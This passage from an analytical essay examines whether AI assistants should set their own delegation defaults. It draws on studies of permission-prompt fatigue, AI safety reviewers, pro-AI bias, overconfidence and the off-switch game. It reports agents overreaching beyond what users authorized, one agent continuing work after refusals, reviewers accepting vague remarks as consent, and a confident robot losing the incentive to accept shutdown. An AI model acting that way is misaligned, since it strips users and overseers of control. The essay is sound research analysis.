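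People could approve requests at these rates and still be reading them. If 97 of every 100 requests are routine steps in a job the user asked for, such as running tests, a careful reader would approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The figure for plans shows that Claude Code users do sometimes refuse. But a plan covers much more than a single command, and a user who rejects one may only want it changed, so it doesn't follow that people want to do 39% of tasks themselves.

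People differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

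### The planted command

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a request they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

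The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed, and both allowed 110. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a disposable environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. The experiment may therefore understate how alert people are on machines they care about. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The comparison also counts only catches, so a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% despite being useless.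 Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that scored higher. These are good reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for ordinary users, but they probably don't fully explain the gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode was still optional then, so the people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

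### How much a predictor can learn from a yes

These results allow a rough estimate of how strongly an approval suggests that a person wants something. Suppose a predictor is 50% sure that a user wants an action. The user would approve it with probability *a* if she wanted it and *b* if she didn't. If she approves, the predictor's confidence should become *a*/(*a* + *b*). The more readily she approves things she doesn't want, the closer *b* comes to *a* and the less the predictor learns.

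In Yan's experiment, participants without software backgrounds who had to approve or reject every action approved 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. The table assumes that Anthropic's testers would approve everything they wanted.

| Whose approvals | Approve if wanted | Approve if unwanted | Confidence after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants | 94% | 40% | 70% |
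| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 100% | 86% | 54% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 100% | 95% | 51% |

The table treats every dangerous or out-of-task action as unwanted, which is only approximately right. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task, and many of them may have been glad of the help. But the difference between the rows is large. Yan's participants answered only 18 plain-language prompts about things like buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Prompts from coding agents can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A person who approves it without opening the script hasn't expressed a preference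 about that code.

A refusal is much stronger evidence. By the same method, one refusal from Yan's participants should make the predictor 91% sure that the action was unwanted, but coding agents rarely get refusals.

A predictor can also go wrong by adding up approvals. Suppose a user approves 95% of the actions she doesn't want, and the predictor sees her approve 50 similar requests in a row. If it counts each approval as independent evidence, its confidence that she wants these actions rises from 50% to 93%, well above the 80% at which the cost rule allowed an assistant to confirm meetings without asking. But if she is clicking out of habit, the habit explains all 50 approvals, and the later ones add almost no evidence.

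Even a careful approval covers less than a default does, because it lets the agent take only one action, after the user has had a chance to look at it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time. Someone like that could approve every request for a year and still want the agent to keep asking.

### Replacing the prompt or distrusting the record

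Anthropic and Amazon conclude from their data that approval prompts protect people poorly and that an AI reviewer should handle most of them. Giri and Raina write that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". Kiro's new feature, "Approve for me", first applies any rules the user has set, including rules that always require a prompt. A language model, currently one of Anthropic's, reviews whatever the rules don't cover. It approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user.

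In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. The model let about 97% of the reviewed actions through without asking the user, referred about 2% to the user, and blocked fewer than 1%. Kiro's users approved actions at a similar rate, 97.1%, but the two figures come from different people and different actions, and they don't show that the model stops the same actions that people would have stopped. Amazon left the feature off by default, so each user decides whether to hand over her approvals, whereas Anthropic made a similar choice on behalf of most of its paying subscribers.

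Salerno and colleagues argue instead that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that a person wants the system to make the same decision for her in future. Yan's data support this. Before the simulated day began, participants said which actions they would want the agent to take automatically, which it should ask about, and which it should never take. In the group that set standing rules, 56 prompts were for overreaching actions that the person had earlier said the agent should never take. People approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, and others may have clicked "Allow" without reconsidering. Yan's study can't distinguish these cases, and neither could a predictor given only the approvals.

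Turning prompts off is also ambiguous. Users started 13.4% of Kiro sessions in a mode that approves everything, and Giri and Raina attribute its popularity to the friction of constant prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents' only alternative to manual approval is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. A person who chooses the reviewer may want fewer interruptions without wanting the agent to do more. She might have chosen one question per task if that had been an option.

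Both conclusions can be right because they concern different decisions. Almost nobody wants an agent to wipe a production database by accident, so the right answer to a dangerous command barely depends on who the user is. The reviewer that catches such commands most reliably should check for them, and Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the AI reviewer does. But the experiment included no cases like the letter of condolence, where two attentive people would reasonably give different answers. The 97% approval rate therefore supports changing who checks for danger, but gives a company little reason to think that a user wants the assistant to write to her friends.

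The same data also raise a problem for asking, since a person who approves shell commands by reflex might approve the condolence letter by reflex too. Two findings give some reason to think she wouldn't. About 77% of the practitioners surveyed said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and Yan's participants refused most of the overreach when they had to approve each action. If an AI reviewer took over the routine safety checks, the remaining prompts could be about decisions on which people differ.

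### When the agent argues for an answer

An approval may also depend on how the agent presents the choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In the underlying study, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use Claude Code to evaluate a policy. The analysts had to choose between two defensible methods at four points. For each choice, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

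The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers put the agent's effect at 72 percentage points, meaning that roughly seven in ten choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

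KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article about the study, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The agent's effect on the final recommendation, whether to expand or end the programme, was smaller and not statistically significant.

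A predictor trained on these choices would mostly have learned how the coins landed. Something similar could happen with delegation if an agent gives its user reasons to approve each request, but the study didn't test that. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable statistical methods in an unfamiliar subject, and the researchers had told the agent to take a side. People may hold firmer views about who should write to their relatives. Still, a company that learns from approvals should at least record how the agent worded each request and give less weight to approvals that followed a one-sided argument.

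### Acting on a guessed goal

Even if the predictor is right that the user would have said yes, it isn't obvious that the agent had her permission. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the term "consent inference problem" for the question of whether a person has consented when a robot works out what she wants and acts without her asking.

People often authorize things without spelling them out. If a user tells an assistant to book a car to the airport, she has implicitly agreed to pay for the car. Yan treats that payment as part of the task, but notes that the user may still want the assistant to ask before spending her money. In Haklidir's example, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third dispose of expired items. Each robot's interpretation may be reasonable, but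 most people wouldn't think tidying included throwing away their belongings.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It had permission to reach those files, but nobody had asked it to edit them. After another practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. The researchers suggest that products should let people distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

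Haklidir proposes that a robot should keep a structured record of what a person has agreed to, including the kinds of action, the place, the period, the exceptions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. It would then calculate a score from 0 to 1 that rises with how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many robots the request has passed through, and how vague it was. Above a threshold, the robot must ask again. With a threshold of 0.45, it must ask before giving a patient medicine three hours after she agreed to "daily care" (a score of 0.495), but it can move a pillow without asking (0.215). For actions nobody can undo, the robot must ask whatever the score. The weights are illustrative, and Haklidir acknowledges that they need empirical work.

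Applied to email, the scheme would require the AI system to ask before sending any message, because nobody can reliably take one back. It would treat a meeting confirmation and a letter of condolence alike, since the score doesn't measure how much the person cares about doing a task herself. In practice, the scheme would set a cautious default for sending and rely on predictions for drafts, sorting and other work that she can reverse.

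Haklidir notes that under European data protection law, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. These rules are a useful test of inferred consent, though they weren't designed to govern actions by autonomous agents. If a model derives a default from a user's clicks, and the default takes effect because she did nothing, her consent is neither specific nor unambiguous. If nobody told her about the default, her consent isn't informed either.

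Nobody consents to a uniform default either, as defenders of prediction could reply, but an agent that drafts without sending does little that needs the user's consent. The more an agent does unasked, the more its authority has to come from something she actually said. A guess about her goal can reasonably settle the ordinary steps of a task she has assigned, especially reversible ones, but it is a much weaker basis for starting a new task or sending something in her name.

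Approvals can still help a system decide what to ask. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and let her confirm it, while still asking about messages to new people. The new default would then rest on what she said she wanted for future messages rather than on an inference from her past approvals.

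## Whether AI systems favour their own involvement

Careless approvals would mislead any predictor, including one with nothing to gain from delegation. A further objection to self-set defaults is that an AI system would recommend more delegation than the evidence supports. This could happen if models rate AI too highly as an option in general, overrate their own ability to do a task, or read a user's words as permission too readily. A model can have one of these tendencies without the others. For example, it might advise every student to study machine learning but still ask before sending each email.

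### AI as a recommendation

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first, they asked the models for five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or startups, using 100 prompts that didn't mention AI. An AI option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study and startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows how often AI belongs in such a list, so the result shows that AI is prominent in models' advice but doesn't show that the advice is wrong. The wording of the prompts, which requested the best options at the moment, also seems to make models mention AI more.

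The other two experiments compared models' estimates with official records. Trabelsi and colleagues matched AI-related jobs in US labour filings with non-AI jobs of the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. To test whether the job title was responsible, the researchers swapped titles within 495 matched pairs, changing nothing else. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more.

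In the last experiment, models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular university programmes had awarded. Relative to the official counts, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for neighbouring ones such as computer science and cybersecurity, with a plausible range of 13% to 46%. The gap was 15% for programmes whose previous year's count was available. All 11 models gave relatively higher estimates for AI programmes in both comparisons.

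Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn this bias from text that associates AI with growth, and perhaps from instructions telling them that they are AI assistants, but they didn't test either explanation. The bias concerns AI as a field. Recommending a degree in AI is very different from offering to write a user's letters, and none of the experiments involved asking a model who should do a task.

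### Choosing between people and algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, used two methods to ask language models who should do a task, and got opposite answers. In one, run in mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

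The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had them bet $100 on one of the two for the next case. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have chosen the human half the time. For predictions of students' performance, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and made no choice in the rest.

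The two methods probably give different results because only the bet includes a record of performance. In the rating question, the model can only draw on general associations, and much of its training text expresses people's distrust of algorithms. In the bet, the model has to work out from the record which predictor was right more often. Smaller models did this badly, so the labels could influence their choice more. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no preference between them. But the prompts for the two methods differed in several ways, and Bo and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They mention training to use software tools as another possibility.

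Results from newer models partly support this explanation. In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The newer models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their preference for the algorithm shrank to a barely detectable level. Their trust ratings were close to neutral overall, though they favoured the algorithm more often than the older models' ratings had.

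The "algorithm" in these tests isn't the model answering the questions, and one variation suggests that this difference matters. In the 2024 version, models gave lower trust ratings when the researchers replaced the word "algorithm" with "LLM agent", which describes something much more like the models themselves. Self-promotion would have produced higher ratings, though this result covers only ratings given when the models were asked directly.

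### What the person would lose

An assistant could also delegate too much because it undervalues what a person gets from doing a task herself. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 800 people and 21 models act as managers who assign projects to a human or an AI worker. For each project, the manager saw how accurate each worker would be and a score from −100 to 100 for how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than her usual work.

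When a project was high-stakes, people treated one point of accuracy as worth about six points of enjoyment, while 11 of the 21 models treated it as worth more than 20. If the AI worker were ten points more accurate than the human, people would tend to leave the project with the human if she would enjoy it about 61 points more than her usual work, but those 11 models would tend to give it to the AI however much she would enjoy it.

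At low stakes, by contrast, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. The models therefore didn't consistently favour the AI worker, but they reacted more strongly than people to how important a task was. In Caro-Burnett's model, the AI and the user disagree because the AI ignores what she gives up by delegating. The results of Collins and colleagues suggest that real models give some weight to that loss, but that many give it almost none once a task is labelled as important. Yet a task's importance to the user can be a reason for her to do it herself, as with a letter of condolence.

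In this experiment the AI worker was a separate system, and the researchers supplied the accuracy figures. A model setting its own default would have to estimate its accuracy itself.

### Predicting success

Most studies find that such estimates are too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished attempt and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

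| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When Gemini estimated its chances before starting, its average answer was 99%.

The researchers also tested whether the models favoured their own work. The GPT model's estimates were 23 points higher for its own attempts than for another company's model, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's attempts than for its own. Estimates were overconfident for every combination of predictor and agent. The main problem was therefore that models overestimated AI agents in general, and a predictor from another company could make the same mistake without any commercial reason to. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction about whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions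 were right.

Overconfidence also affects which tasks a model takes on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

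Newer models make similar mistakes. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete almost everything. In the later stages of a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, a model dropped a piece of bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread.

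Some errors make an agent look worse than it is. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' forecasts of how long they would need for 222 tasks with the time they took. It found that 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. An assistant that overestimates its working time has a reason to recommend itself less often. But a user deciding whether to delegate an email probably cares more about whether the assistant will get it right than about whether it takes six minutes or fifteen.

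A biased estimate can still be useful if it is higher for tasks that go well than for tasks that go badly. All eight models in the household tests gave estimates that followed this pattern to some degree, and a simple correction based on past results made each model's stated confidence more accurate. A similar correction worked very well for GPT-5.2 Codex. A separate predictor could therefore make good use of the delegate's confidence after adjusting it downward.

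### Acting or handing back

An overconfident model doesn't necessarily act too often, because it may also require high confidence before acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured these tendencies separately. They had eight models predict real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer rated higher. After each prediction, the model could act on it or hand the case to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and found the level of accuracy at which each model acted half the time.

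For GPT-5-mini, that accuracy level was 53%, so it would often act when it was little more accurate than a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano, from the same company, it was 91%. Two other models handed back more than half of cases at any accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how readily it would act. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested, but some of the most overconfident models were also among the most cautious. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at about 97% but still handed back most cases. The models' actual average accuracies were between 75% and 80%.

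The correct threshold in this experiment is again 1 − *c*/*L*, as in the cost rule, or 80% if an error is five times as bad as a question. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points will start to act when it is right only 65% of the time. The expected loss from acting is then 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for asking.

Developers can change this behaviour. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as handing a case back, and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. They also trained another model to explicitly compare the harm of an error with that of handing the case back. It then chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included an accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without one. A working email assistant rarely has such a figure for a given message.

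This is strong evidence against a universal tendency to act. But the models were judging whether their answers were good enough, not whether the person would rather make the decision herself.

### Reading words as permission

A well-calibrated assistant could still exceed its authority by misreading what the user said. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calls the limit of that authority the user's "effective mandate", or what a reasonable user would think she had authorized. Both the agent and the AI reviewer that checks its actions can misjudge this limit.

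The best-known figures for a reviewer come from a test that Anthropic published when it introduced auto mode in March 2026. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had later flagged as overreaching. That is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

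In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted a loosely related remark as consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history on a shared server. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

The reviewer's fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reasons about each flagged action and can allow it. More than half of the misses arose in the second stage. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. If one action in a thousand overreaches, the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions and let through about one more overreaching action. That trade is worthwhile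 unless the overreach is around 800 times as bad as a needless block. The reviewer's leniency is therefore partly Anthropic's choice about which errors to accept, not just a result of the model's training.

Later figures vary widely. In the August 2026 test with planted commands, the reviewer blocked 89%, but the commands were plainly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles ambiguous consent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

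*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) focused on actions outside what the user had authorized, and found much higher miss rates. Claude Code's reviewer missed 67% of 24 such actions, Codex's missed 92% of 84, and that of Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 80% of 35. The actions differed from those in Anthropic's test, so the figures don't show that its reviewer had got worse. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorized reduced the miss rates to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. The reviewers also wrongly blocked fewer authorized actions. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. The reviewers mostly lacked information about the user's wishes, which a more capable model can't supply if nobody has recorded it.

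Agents respond similarly to explicit limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested harmless tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its instructions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what the user had authorized, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing, overreached much less often than agents with more permissive designs, so the product's default seems to matter as well as the model. In *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless tasks led to unauthorized actions, but the researchers had chosen scenarios likely to provoke them.

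Most of these benchmarks count only one kind of mistake. *Probing agent overeagerness*, for example, excludes needless questions and refusals from its scoring. On such a test, an agent that overreaches in 17% of runs and asks needlessly in 40% would look biased toward acting, even though it holds back by mistake more often than it overreaches.

### Questions and interruptions

Some evidence from real use suggests that at least one agent often stops to consult users on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post about the report by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns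 on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and these figures suggest that the training has some effect. They are hard to reconcile with a model that always takes as much control as it can. But why Claude stopped matters more here than how often it stopped. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Most of the questions were therefore about how to do work the user had already handed over, not whether Claude should do it.

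Interruptions also aren't a good measure of how often users wanted to be asked, because a user can interrupt only if she is watching and notices a problem in time. About 7% of interruptions happened because users wanted to take the next step themselves, and these cases come closest to showing that the default for delegation was wrong. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. The sessions also date from before auto mode. At that time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve actions, so the model had less need to ask for approval in its own words.

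### The missing comparison

None of these studies had a model set the default for its own role and compared its choice with that of a disinterested predictor. Researchers could test this by adapting the salary experiment's title swap. They would give a model one user's history and ask it to choose among the four inbox settings, from drafts only to handling everything. In some runs they would tell the model that it will be the assistant, and in others that the assistant will be a rival company's model or a human secretary. The history and the assistant's stated reliability would stay the same. If the model chose looser settings for itself than for an equally reliable rival, it would be favouring its own involvement. They could repeat the test with a prompt that mentioned the provider's revenue, to see whether a commercial interest changed the model's choice.

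They would also need to include each user's own considered choice in the comparison. The overconfidence results suggest that a model could treat itself and its rivals alike and still recommend delegating too much to all of them. Swapping the labels would not reveal that error, and a second AI predictor might make the same one.

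## Whether self-set defaults drift toward more delegation

The default a model sets for a user could drift toward more delegation than she wants, even if the model treats itself and its rivals alike. This can happen whenever a default shifts toward delegation more easily than away from it. Several ordinary features of assistants and their users create that imbalance, even when the AI isn't self-interested.

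### How a default can loosen on its own

People tend to leave defaults alone. This habit preserves changes to a default but doesn't cause them. If an assistant starts confirming meetings for a user as a trial and she does nothing, the trial becomes permanent. A trial in which the assistant hands a task back to her would last just as well, but a company has less reason to run it, because she would notice the extra work and might complain.

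The assistant may also record her silence as consent. She might say nothing because she is pleased, because she hasn't looked in the sent folder, or because finding the setting is too much trouble. If she undoes 20% of the actions she didn't want, silence follows all the wanted actions and 80% of the unwanted ones. An assistant that was 50% sure she wanted an action should then be only 56% sure after hearing nothing. If it wrongly assumes that she undoes 80% of unwanted actions, it will be 83% sure, which is above the 80% threshold at which the cost rule allowed it to confirm meetings without asking.

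*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) shows how a product might turn such records into a default. It describes a prototype coding agent that learns when to check in from one developer's approvals, refusals and corrections. A small statistical model, separate from the language model that writes the code, scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, the developer's past answers and the agent's confidence. Depending on the score, the agent stops to ask, goes ahead and flags the action, or goes ahead and mentions it only in a summary at the end. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions.

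In the researchers' test, Hedwig recorded any simulated developer who approved at least 90% of requests as preferring fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so by that rule a typical user would also be recorded as preferring fewer check-ins, whether or not she read the prompts.

Hedwig lets developers inspect what it has learned, revoke a single permission, and set hard limits that the language model can't override. It always checks with the developer before some actions, such as structural changes to the interface that other programs rely on, so it asked about 4 of 11 changes even for a permissive developer, compared with 6 for a cautious one. But Shukla and colleagues tested it on invented histories and two short tasks, which can't show how its settings would change over a year with a real person.

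### When a confident system stops asking

A system that is sure what a person wants has little reason to ask her, and once it stops asking, it no longer finds out when it is wrong. The first half of this argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human but doesn't know *U*. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

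If the human knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, acting is worth E[*U*], and switching off is worth nothing. The robot's gain from leaving the decision to her is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

which is never negative. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to keep its off-switch working, and a robot that is certain has none. For an email that is worth 5 if the user wants it sent and −5 if she doesn't, the gain shrinks as follows.

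| Confidence that she wants it | Value of acting | Value of letting her decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.90 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

In the original game, letting her decide has no downside. If each question lowers her payoff by 1, an assistant that serves her faithfully will ask at 70% confidence and act without asking at 90%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, which gives a confident robot another reason to bypass her. Carey (2018) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's confidence may be mistaken. If its designers gave it a faulty model of human preferences, it may lose the incentive to accept a shutdown command it should obey.

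The game has only one round, but an email assistant faces the same choice every day. While it keeps asking the user, each answer can correct its estimate of what she wants. Once it stops asking, a wrong estimate can last indefinitely, even if it was right until she changed her mind. An assistant that wrongly concludes that she doesn't want help can also get stuck, but she can ask for help, and she has a reason to because she still has the work to do.

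Careless approvals make this trap more likely. Suppose an assistant stops asking about a type of task after five approvals in a row. A user who wants to keep the task but still approves 40% of the prompts would reach that point after about 160 prompts on average. Yan's participants approved overreaching actions at that rate. If she approved 86%, as Anthropic's testers did with the planted command, it would take about eight prompts.

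### When people adapt

People also adjust to what an assistant does for them. Someone who hasn't arranged a meeting herself for a year may be slower at it than she was, which makes delegating the better choice. She may also come to see the assistant's decisions as her own. More than half of the analysts studied by Herdağdelen and colleagues saw their final recommendation that way. Yet in an exploratory analysis, the methods that the agent had favoured at random predicted 82% of the analysts' choices between expanding the programme and ending it, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common choice. The study covered a single task and concerned what people concluded, so it is only indirect evidence about how much they would delegate after months of use.

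Users sometimes adapt for good reasons. A user who has read fifty of the assistant's confirmations and found them all fine has a better-informed preference than she had on the first day. Her considered wishes are harder to determine if she delegates because she has forgotten how to do the task or that she used to enjoy it.

### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers only to show how the mechanisms combine. Suppose a person always wants an assistant to handle 40% of the types of task in her inbox. Each month the assistant tries taking over 10% of the types it doesn't yet handle. She reverses 20% of the delegations she doesn't want, and no other types of task return to her.

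The assistant eventually takes over all of the 40% that she wants to delegate, since nobody takes those tasks back. Let *u* be the percentage of task types that it handles against her wishes, out of the 60% she wants to keep. It stops growing when the tasks the assistant takes each month equal the tasks she takes back:

0.1(60 − *u*) = 0.2*u*, which gives *u* = 20.

Delegation settles at 60%, compared with the 40% she wants, even though the assistant isn't designed to take on more work or to favor either of them doing it. The table shows what happens if she pays less attention, or if the assistant also drops a random 10% of its tasks each month and she asks for 20% of the tasks she wants it to do but it isn't doing.

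| What she reverses each month | Does the assistant also withdraw? | Delegated and wanted | Delegated but unwanted | Total delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of unwanted delegations | No | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 5% of unwanted delegations | No | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% of unwanted delegations | Yes | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| 5% of unwanted delegations | Yes | 30% | 24% | 54% |

Without withdrawals, if the assistant tries new tasks at a rate *a* and the user reverses unwanted ones at a rate *r*, it ends up with *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the tasks she wanted to keep for herself. If *a* is 10% a month, that is a third of them when she reverses 20% a month and two-thirds when she reverses 5%. If the assistant starts with exactly the 40% of tasks she wants to delegate, it has 46% of all tasks after the first month in both cases, but after a year it has about 60% with the higher reversal rate and 74% with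 the lower one.

Random withdrawal brings the total share of delegated task types much closer to 40%, but some settings are still wrong. For the attentive user, it reduces unwanted delegations from 20% to 15% of task types and leaves her doing 10% that she would rather hand over. The assistant then gets 25% of task types wrong instead of 20%, although fewer of the mistakes are over-delegation errors, which are usually more serious. For the inattentive user, withdrawal reduces the share of task types the assistant gets wrong from 40% to 34%. She benefits more because withdrawal partly makes up for her inattention.

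Delegation also drifts less when the predictor is more accurate. If the assistant tried only 2% a month of the tasks she wanted to keep, delegation would settle at about 45% without any withdrawals. If her reversals then fell to 5%, delegation would still reach 57%, so accuracy doesn't fully make up for her inattention.

The result changes more fundamentally if her wishes adapt. Suppose that each month she comes to want 5% of the delegations she had not wanted, and never stops wanting any she already wanted. The 40% then rises too, and delegation settles only at 100%. The assistant's settings then match her wishes perfectly, so comparing the two would reveal no error.

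### Systems that shape the preferences they learn

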